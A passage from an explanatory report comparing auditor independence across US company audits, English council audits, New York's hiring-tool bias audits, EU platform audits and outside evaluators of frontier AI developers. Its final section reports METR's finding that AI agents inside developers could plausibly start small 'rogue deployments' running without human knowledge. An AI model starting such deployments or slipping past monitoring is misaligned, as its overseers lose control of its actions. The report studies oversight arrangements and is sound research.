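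The results for other firms count somewhat against favouritism towards the Big Four. Among annually inspected American firms outside the global networks, the deficiency rate fell from 52 to 18 per cent, a slightly larger proportional drop than the Big Four's. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose from 24 to 26 per cent, which suggests that inspectors had not become more lenient with everybody. Better audits may also explain the falls. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the board was still trying to identify the causes.

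The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, offers a different reason for calm in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). It notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a company correcting its accounts. That is reassuring about the accounts but less so about the auditors, because an auditor can reach the right verdict without doing the checks. A Gujarat auditor who made up a pollution reading within the legal limit also reached the right verdict if the factory was in fact clean.

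The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, has less protection than it once seemed to. The SEC appoints its members, approves its budget and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, has been able to remove members without giving a reason. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Ellis (2026) reports that the board's budget was cut by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent.

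Enforcement also fell. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cornerstone Research found that 28 of the cases about company audits came before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five came afterwards. Logothetis became chair in February 2026 and by June was planning to overhaul inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026).

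The studies of the PCAOB's first two decades give good reason to think that public inspection improved audits. They can't show that it still does after a change in who controls the inspector. The PCAOB for AI that some people have proposed would face the same difficulty.

### Councils and the Audit Commission

For many years from 1983, the Audit Commission, a national public body, appointed the auditor of every English council. Councils paid for their audits but could not choose or dismiss their auditors. The Commission used its own staff for about 70 per cent of the work and private firms for the rest. It also set the fees, wrote the code that auditors followed and checked the quality of their work.

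John Magill's investigation of Westminster City Council shows what an auditor in that position could do. Magill, a partner in a private firm, looked into claims that the council's Conservative leaders had sold council homes in marginal wards to people they expected to vote for them. In 1996, after about seven years, he held six people liable for £31.6 million. The highest court upheld the case against the former leader, Shirley Porter, in 2001. An auditor who needed Westminster's leaders to reappoint him would have had a strong reason to drop the matter earlier. This is one unusual case, and the law gave council auditors stronger powers than company auditors had.

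In 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the Commission and let councils choose their own auditors. It expected a competitive market to cost less. The Commission's audit staff moved to private firms in 2012, and the Commission closed in March 2015.

The Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 let councils choose their own auditors or join a shared scheme, and about 98 per cent joined the scheme when it began with the accounts for 2018–19. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company set up by the Local Government Association, runs the scheme and had already been managing the Commission's old contracts. A council choosing its own auditor would have had to set up an independent panel and find a willing firm, which may explain the scheme's popularity better than any enthusiasm for strict auditors.

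According to its *2025/26 audit fee scale*, PSAA appoints the auditors, sets a scale of fees and monitors whether the firms stay independent and keep to their contracts. It also holds those contracts itself (PSAA, 2026), so a council that falls out with its auditor has no contract to end.

| Power | Listed American company | English council in PSAA's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The board's audit committee | PSAA |
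| Setting the fee | The committee, by negotiation | PSAA, after consulting councils |
| Paying | The company | The council |
| Ending the appointment | The committee | PSAA |
| Writing the rules for the audit | The PCAOB | The National Audit Office and the Financial Reporting Council |

Council auditors are formally much more independent than company auditors, but this has mattered less than PSAA's lack of control over the scope of an audit and how long it takes.

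### The collapse in on-time audits

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government, and PSAA have recorded how many councils, police bodies and fire authorities had their accounts audited by the official deadline.

| Accounts for | Deadline | Audited on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 30 September 2016 | 97% |
| 2017–18 | 31 July 2018 | 87% |
| 2018–19 | 31 July 2019 | 57% |
| 2019–20 | 30 November 2020 | 45% |
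| 2020–21 | 30 September 2021 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 30 November 2022 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 30 September 2023 | 1% |
| 2023–24 | 28 February 2025 | 90% |
| 2024–25 | 27 February 2026 | 92% |

The figure for 2015–16 comes from the NAO, and those in the next three rows come from the NAO's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England 2020* (2021). The rest come from PSAA's *2020/21 audited accounts* (2021) and its monthly data (PSAA, 2026).

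The recovery at the bottom of the table comes mostly from disclaimed accounts and later deadlines. The government cleared the backlog by setting final "backstop" dates. An auditor who had not finished by then had to publish a disclaimer, a statement that the auditor can't give an opinion. Disclaimed accounts count as complete. The new deadlines were also about eleven months after the end of the financial year, whereas councils once had four months. A council that had published nothing for three years could therefore move into the "on time" column without anyone having checked its figures.

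In June 2026 the NAO declined to give an opinion on the Whole of Government Accounts, which combine the finances of thousands of public bodies. It was the third year running that it had done so because of gaps in English local audit, according to Public Finance's *NAO disclaims Whole of Government Accounts opinion again because of local audit* (2026). Only 5 per cent of English local authorities had supplied audited figures for 2024–25 in time, as Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (2026) reports.

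### Why the audits were late

Sir Tony Redmond, a former council chief executive, reviewed the system for the government in 2020. He found that fees were at least 25 per cent lower than a proper audit needed. PSAA's *Audit Quality Monitoring Report 2020/21* repeats his description of council audit as "under-resourced, undervalued". PSAA's first round of contracts had cut the standard fees by 23 per cent for 2018–19, and the share of audits finished on time fell by thirty percentage points that year.

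In Gujarat, externally appointed auditors received much higher fees, whereas PSAA paid its auditors less. A fixed fee gives an auditor no reason to do more work than it covers.

Low fees can't be the only explanation. Standard fees rose by about 150 per cent for 2023–24, yet many audits of those accounts still ended in disclaimers. An auditor who inherits several unaudited years has no reliable opening figures, and a higher fee doesn't bring back experienced staff who have left.

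Staff were already scarce before the pandemic. The NAO blamed the loss of experienced people from council finance departments and audit firms, according to the accountancy institute ICAEW. Council accounts contain items that company auditors rarely see, such as housing revenue accounts and roads, so firms could not easily fill the gap with auditors from other departments. Covid-19 made this worse, but the fall from 87 to 57 per cent happened before it. An earlier deadline probably caused some of the fall from 97 to 87 per cent.

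The audits also became more demanding. After several corporate scandals, the Financial Reporting Council, which inspects the larger council audits, expected auditors to question figures more closely. Much of the extra work concerned the valuation of land and buildings. A council rarely plans to sell its schools or its town hall, so residents gain little from a more precise valuation of them.

The auditors' incentives may have contributed to this. PSAA's scheme had removed most of the gain from pleasing a council, but auditors still had to worry about the inspectors. An auditor who spent three more months on a property valuation annoyed the council, but the council could not dismiss him, and he was safer if the inspectors picked that audit. Auditors had become slow and cautious partly because nobody who used the accounts could press them to finish, so the problem was not capture.

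Redmond also blamed the loss of a single overseer. After the Audit Commission closed, PSAA awarded the contracts, the NAO wrote the audit code, the Financial Reporting Council and ICAEW inspected the work, and the ministry set the deadlines. Even if each did its own job reasonably, nobody was responsible for whether fees, standards and deadlines fitted together. A minister, Miatta Fahnbulleh, told MPs that the system was "broken" and fragmented (Parallel Parliament, *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate*, 2025).

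This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the Commission closed within a few years of the fee cuts and the tougher inspections. A single body could also have made the same mistakes, since the Commission itself had cut fees by up to 40 per cent in 2012 when it moved its audits to private firms. The NAO (2023) had no published data on whether councils had prepared their draft accounts on time, so it is unclear how much of the delay was the auditors' fault.

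The collapse had very little to do with who chose the auditors, since an outside body appointed them both when 97 per cent of audits were on time and when 1 per cent were. The auditors also seem to have remained independent. In October 2020 Croydon Council's appointed auditor, Grant Thornton, published a report accusing the council of "collective corporate blindness" to its financial position, and weeks later the council in effect declared itself insolvent. But outside appointment did not ensure good or prompt work. The Financial Reporting Council inspected fifteen large local audits in 2019–20 and found that nine needed improvement.

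### The Local Audit Office

Parliament has now gone back to a single overseer, the Local Audit Office. The Act that created it became law on 29 April 2026 (Poole and De Nictolis, 2026, *The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026*), and the office opened on 1 December. It will take on its full responsibilities in stages until April 2027 (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*).

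Under the Act, the Office will appoint an auditor for every council, police body and fire authority, so councils will lose the right to choose their own. It must tell a council whom it proposes and listen to any objection, but it makes the decision. It will also set the fee, and must give reasons if it charges a council more than its published table indicates. Only the Office will be able to remove an auditor. It will take over the audit code from the NAO, and must keep a register of approved auditors or pick another body to do so.

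The housing secretary can give the Office general directions, but not directions about a particular council. This limit matters because ministers often belong to a different party from a council's leaders and might want its auditor replaced. Ministers can ask the Office to review a council that is persistently late, and must then publish a summary of what the Office finds.

The Office may also carry out audits itself or set up a firm to do them, as the Audit Commission once did with its own staff. The government's *Local Audit Transition Plan* presents this as a response to the shortage of auditors. This power creates a conflict of interest, because the Office could have to choose between itself and a private firm, and would write the rules its own auditors follow. The Act requires independent people to inspect any audits the Office does, but lets the Office arrange those inspections.

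Bill Butler chairs both the new Office and PSAA, whose current round of contracts runs to 2029–30. PSAA says arrangements are in place to keep the two independent. Sharing a chairman should make the handover easier, but it also means the leader of the new system is partly responsible for the old one. In June he told MPs that council audit had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*).

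*Overhauling the local audit system* (2026), which the housing ministry (MHCLG) published the day before the launch, includes plans for simpler accounts and a larger pool of audit firms. These measures address the causes of the delays more directly than the new appointment rules do. PSAA found an auditor for every council in its scheme for 2022–23, but five of those audits were still unfinished in May 2026.

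## Audits of hiring software in New York and of large platforms in the EU

Two recent laws on algorithms let the company under audit choose its auditor, whereas an outside body chooses the auditor for nearly every English council. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The EU law is much stricter about the auditor's independence, but the New York law has produced more useful evidence because researchers have collected its audits and state officials have examined how the city enforces it.

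### What a bias audit calculates

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

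The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84.

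American federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

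For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. An honest auditor who did only what the rules require would report an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them are men, 8 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the audits for using measures that do not match how employers use the tools.

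### Who counts as independent

The city's rules require an independent auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the software's vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

This is broader than the House of Commons rule of 1801 on landowners' agents, but it has a similar weakness, because it covers the auditor's current ties and not the hope of future work. The rules do not stop an auditor from selling the vendor other services a month after the audit, or from auditing the same tool for twenty years. They do not expressly ban fees that depend on the result, although an auditor paid such a fee could hardly claim to be impartial.

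The rules also don't specify who selects and pays the auditor. The employer can do both, or the vendor can arrange an audit of its own product. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) criticised the original proposal for not explaining how to select or vet them. It also describes an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, in which the auditors let the company help frame the questions.

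Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors had enormous difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. They also disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

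The law places the duty on the employer, which makes access harder because most employers lease the software from a vendor that trains and maintains it. An employer could hire a strict auditor and still be unable to provide the data the auditor needed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data requirements and reliability among the law's problems. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that sells software for these audits.

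### 391 employers and 18 audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures are weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

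These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it will "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent, and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each, needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weights all three equally does not. Applicants cannot see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit. Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of which tools need an audit until most companies considered theirs exempt.

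Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, have one that the law does not cover, or be ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York.

This gap is separate from weak auditor independence. Even if the city assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat, an employer that had decided the law didn't cover it would still not be audited.

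### Missing audits and missing applicants

The audits that employers published were mostly favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It did not answer the researchers, and may have stopped using the tool in the city.

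If employers post only favourable audits, the published ones will look good even when every auditor is honest. The same happens when bond issuers publish only their highest rating. The published ratios therefore cannot show whether New York's auditors are lenient or whether the tools are fair.

An employer may also save money by breaking the posting rule, because a bad impact ratio on a public website is evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year.

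Suppose that posting a bad audit adds a 5 per cent chance of losing a $5 million case, an expected cost of $250,000. If the city catches one in ten employers that hide their audits and fines each the yearly maximum, hiding an audit costs about $55,000 on average. On these invented figures, the city would have to catch about 46 per cent of them to make posting cheaper.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Finding the audits took hundreds of hours, because the city has no public collection of them and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

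They also found that missing information about applicants could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool selected 20 of them, the true rate for women would be 110 out of 300, and the ratio would fall to 0.73.

The auditor must report how many applicants fall into this unknown category, but the department's guidance bars the auditor from estimating their sex or race. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, this exclusion removed a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. It has a reasonable purpose, since a ratio based on a handful of people can be very misleading. These omissions come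 from the city's rules and the available data, so a more independent auditor would probably have made most of them too.

### The State Comptroller's review

In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

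Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 potential problems concerned the auditor's independence, and others the quality of the audit, its data or how the company had posted it. The potential problems are good evidence that the department's checks were weak, but they don't measure how many auditors favoured their clients.

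The review was also a weaker test than the back-checks in Gujarat, because it compared two readings of the same audits, while the back-checks compared two sets of measurements. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review left out employers that should have posted an audit but did not.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 information line never reached the department. One call handler told the caller to complain to the employer. The Comptroller found that the department had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no such power.

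The department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to check audits more thoroughly and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. Because the department relies on complaints, and many of them never reach it, it would have little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

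Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The note advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. However, most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and law firms have a commercial reason to warn clients about enforcement.

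### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The DSA largely avoids New York's coverage problem. The European Commission decides which services are "very large", using a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a platform cannot exempt itself by changing how it describes its use of software. The Commission designated 19 services in April 2023, and their first audits were due by the end of August 2024, according to EU Reporter.

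The platform chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. It must also verify that the auditor is capable and independent, following the steps in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The platform is therefore the first to judge whether the auditor it chose is independent enough.

Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, limits that choice. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the twelve months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the twelve months after. As under the American limits on consulting, the platform could still offer the auditor unrelated work, such as tax advice. It could also offer related work once the year is over.

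An auditor also may not audit the same platform under Article 37 for more than ten consecutive years. The first audits were due in 2024, so this limit could not have forced any platform to change auditors through the 2026 round. An auditor in its first year can hope for nine more annual audits. Gujarat had a limit of three years, and its auditors still invented readings.

### The ban on result-based fees

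Article 37 also bans fees that depend on the result of the audit. The earlier inequality shows how much this can achieve. If a client offers a bonus B for a favourable opinion, the auditor gains by softening the report when

(r_soft − r_strict) × V + B > p × L

In the earlier example, a bonus of £200,000 would raise the auditor's gain from £300,000 to £500,000. The ban removes the bonus, but the remaining £300,000 is three times the expected cost of exposure. Enclosure commissioners' daily fees did not depend on the result either.

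A fixed fee also does not stop a platform from asking several audit firms how they would interpret a vague obligation and hiring the most lenient one, much as bond issuers shop among rating agencies.

The ban is still worth having, because a bonus for a clean report is the most direct way to buy one. It could allow auditors to be paid for accuracy, as they were in Gujarat.

| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act |
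|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the law covers | The employer, in practice | The European Commission |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or the software's vendor | The platform |
| Other work for the client | No limit before or after the audit, unless it involved the tool | No related services for twelve months before or after |
| Longest engagement | No limit | Ten consecutive years |
| Fees tied to the result | No express ban | Banned |
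| Who receives the results | The public, as a summary on the employer's website | The Commission, national regulators and the public |

### Testing the platform audits

The European Commission intended the published reports to let regulators and the public compare platforms. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising the firm's services, warns that customers, competitors and the media will see any failure to comply, and that a platform can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. This penalty is far heavier than New York's $1,500 a day, but the platform pays it. A lenient auditor would suffer only indirectly, for example by losing other clients over the scandal.

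Some of the obligations are also hard to audit. A second audit team can check whether a platform has a working complaints form, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether the platform has done enough to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

Auditors may hire outside experts for such questions. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) doubts that the main auditor would always faithfully report a subcontractor's negative opinion. The main auditor holds the contract with the platform and may not know enough about algorithms to judge the expert's work. Accounting firms already have trouble supervising the local firms that audit parts of a multinational company, though that work is much more familiar to them.

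The European Commission can also investigate platforms, and its findings could be used to check an auditor's. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue check marks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. But it had sent X preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, before the first audits were due. An auditor who criticised X on these points that August would already have known the regulator's view, so the criticism would be weak evidence that audits could find such problems on their own.

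A better test would use obligations on which the auditor gave an opinion before the Commission made its view public. The auditor and the Commission would also need to have examined the same months. Otherwise, the platform might have changed a feature between the two periods, and a favourable audit and an adverse Commission finding could both be right.

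## Evaluators hired by frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have more say over their evaluators than large platforms have over their auditors under the Digital Services Act. They can decide whether to invite an evaluator, what the evaluator may see and, often, how much of the evaluation the public may read.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of the year, most outside assessments relied on public information and on products that anyone could use. A developer that shared anything private usually did so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely saw. The developer could also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

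The best-documented evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks autonomously. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with several other organisations. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

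METR easily passes the financial part of that test. The operational part is harder, because METR cannot study a company from the inside without the company's permission.

### What an unpaid evaluator stands to lose

Donors fund most of METR's work, and a contract with the European Union's AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR has accepted no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

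METR accepts large numbers of free tokens from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers normally charge for them by volume. If a developer stopped providing free tokens, METR could still buy them for any model sold publicly, though it would have less money for other work. But it could not buy access to unreleased models or a company's internal data.

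In the earlier inequality for softening a report, V can therefore be something other than a fee. For METR, it is the value of future access, which METR needs for its research and which presumably helps it attract donors. If a gentle report makes a developer more likely to invite METR back, METR has something to gain from writing one. It also has a lot to lose, since its donors pay for accurate work and might leave if they learned it had softened a report.

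METR has described this pressure itself. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside those companies might start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

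METR wrote in the report that its work relied on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is more of a concession, since a regulator would want to know which company had the worst safeguards.

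METR also let each company leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the published report would have covered only the other four, and every sentence in it could still have been true. Outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened.

### Control over publication

METR's freedom to publish has grown. Some of its earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. In the pilot, the companies saw a draft one week before publication and could comment, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole.

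| Assessment | What the developer could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Some earlier evaluations | Approve or refuse the report | What the developer approved |
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Redact its private information, or leave silently | Which redactions METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted material, and whether findings depended on it |

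A redaction does less harm if the evaluator has read the hidden passage and can tell readers whether it matters. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic showed it drafts with and without the redactions, and METR commented on the redactions in its review. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the material omitted from the public version, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the omissions affected the conclusions.

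This works only if readers trust METR, because they can't compare the two versions themselves. Developers also granted these terms voluntarily. A company that disliked its last report could ask for a veto over the next one, and METR would have to accept or go without access.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest test of these arrangements so far took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, since a speedup could leave people less time to find and fix safety problems in each new model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it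 free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR called the access unprecedented, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

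According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published report. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

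The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could print. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. That material may be less decisive than he expects, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it.

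#### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

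METR calculated from the private figures that, by one of the company's leading indicators, progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. The public wording, "less than two", was technically accurate, but the gap of 0.03 was tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who had read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

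METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the review came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

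#### Signs of capture and of independence

An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably would not have published the comparison with the August report or told readers how much Anthropic had hidden. METR's finding that research had doubled in speed is weaker evidence of independence, because it supported Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and was unlikely to deter investors. Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down.

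Not all of METR's researchers expected that answer. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of METR had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They may have changed their minds because the evidence was good, or because eleven weeks inside a company, working with its data, led them to see things more as its staff did.

A review from May 2026 is better evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic. In a risk report that February, Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate, objecting to a staff survey that had a small sample and coarse questions, and in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR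 also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report, but told readers to rely on its original review.

METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in both reviews but accepted its conclusion about catastrophic risk. An evaluator that wanted to look independent without causing much trouble might do the same, but so would an honest one if the risk really was low. Readers cannot tell from the reviews alone which explanation is correct.

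Before the assessment appeared, the blogger SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

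METR's reviews pointed out Anthropic's mistakes despite their close ties, which addresses part of this criticism but not the complaint about authority. Anthropic also decides how much of METR's reasoning other people can check. A second evaluator could test METR's conclusion only if Anthropic let it see the same evidence, so nobody has been able to run anything like Gujarat's back-checks.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

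METR's work at Anthropic began as an arrangement between the two organisations. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a more general commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, signed for its AI business, xAI.

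*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up. First, the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems found.

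The committee resembles the board committees that oversee financial audits at American companies, but Mascellino says only that it would oversee the auditor, not necessarily choose it. He also describes no duty to publish the auditor's findings, so a company could receive a damning report, discuss it at a board meeting and tell nobody else.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so no regulator can punish a company for ignoring it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly.

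The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a list that the six companies had agreed to. By 31 December each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these commitments are still voluntary and that auditors have no deadline for finishing.

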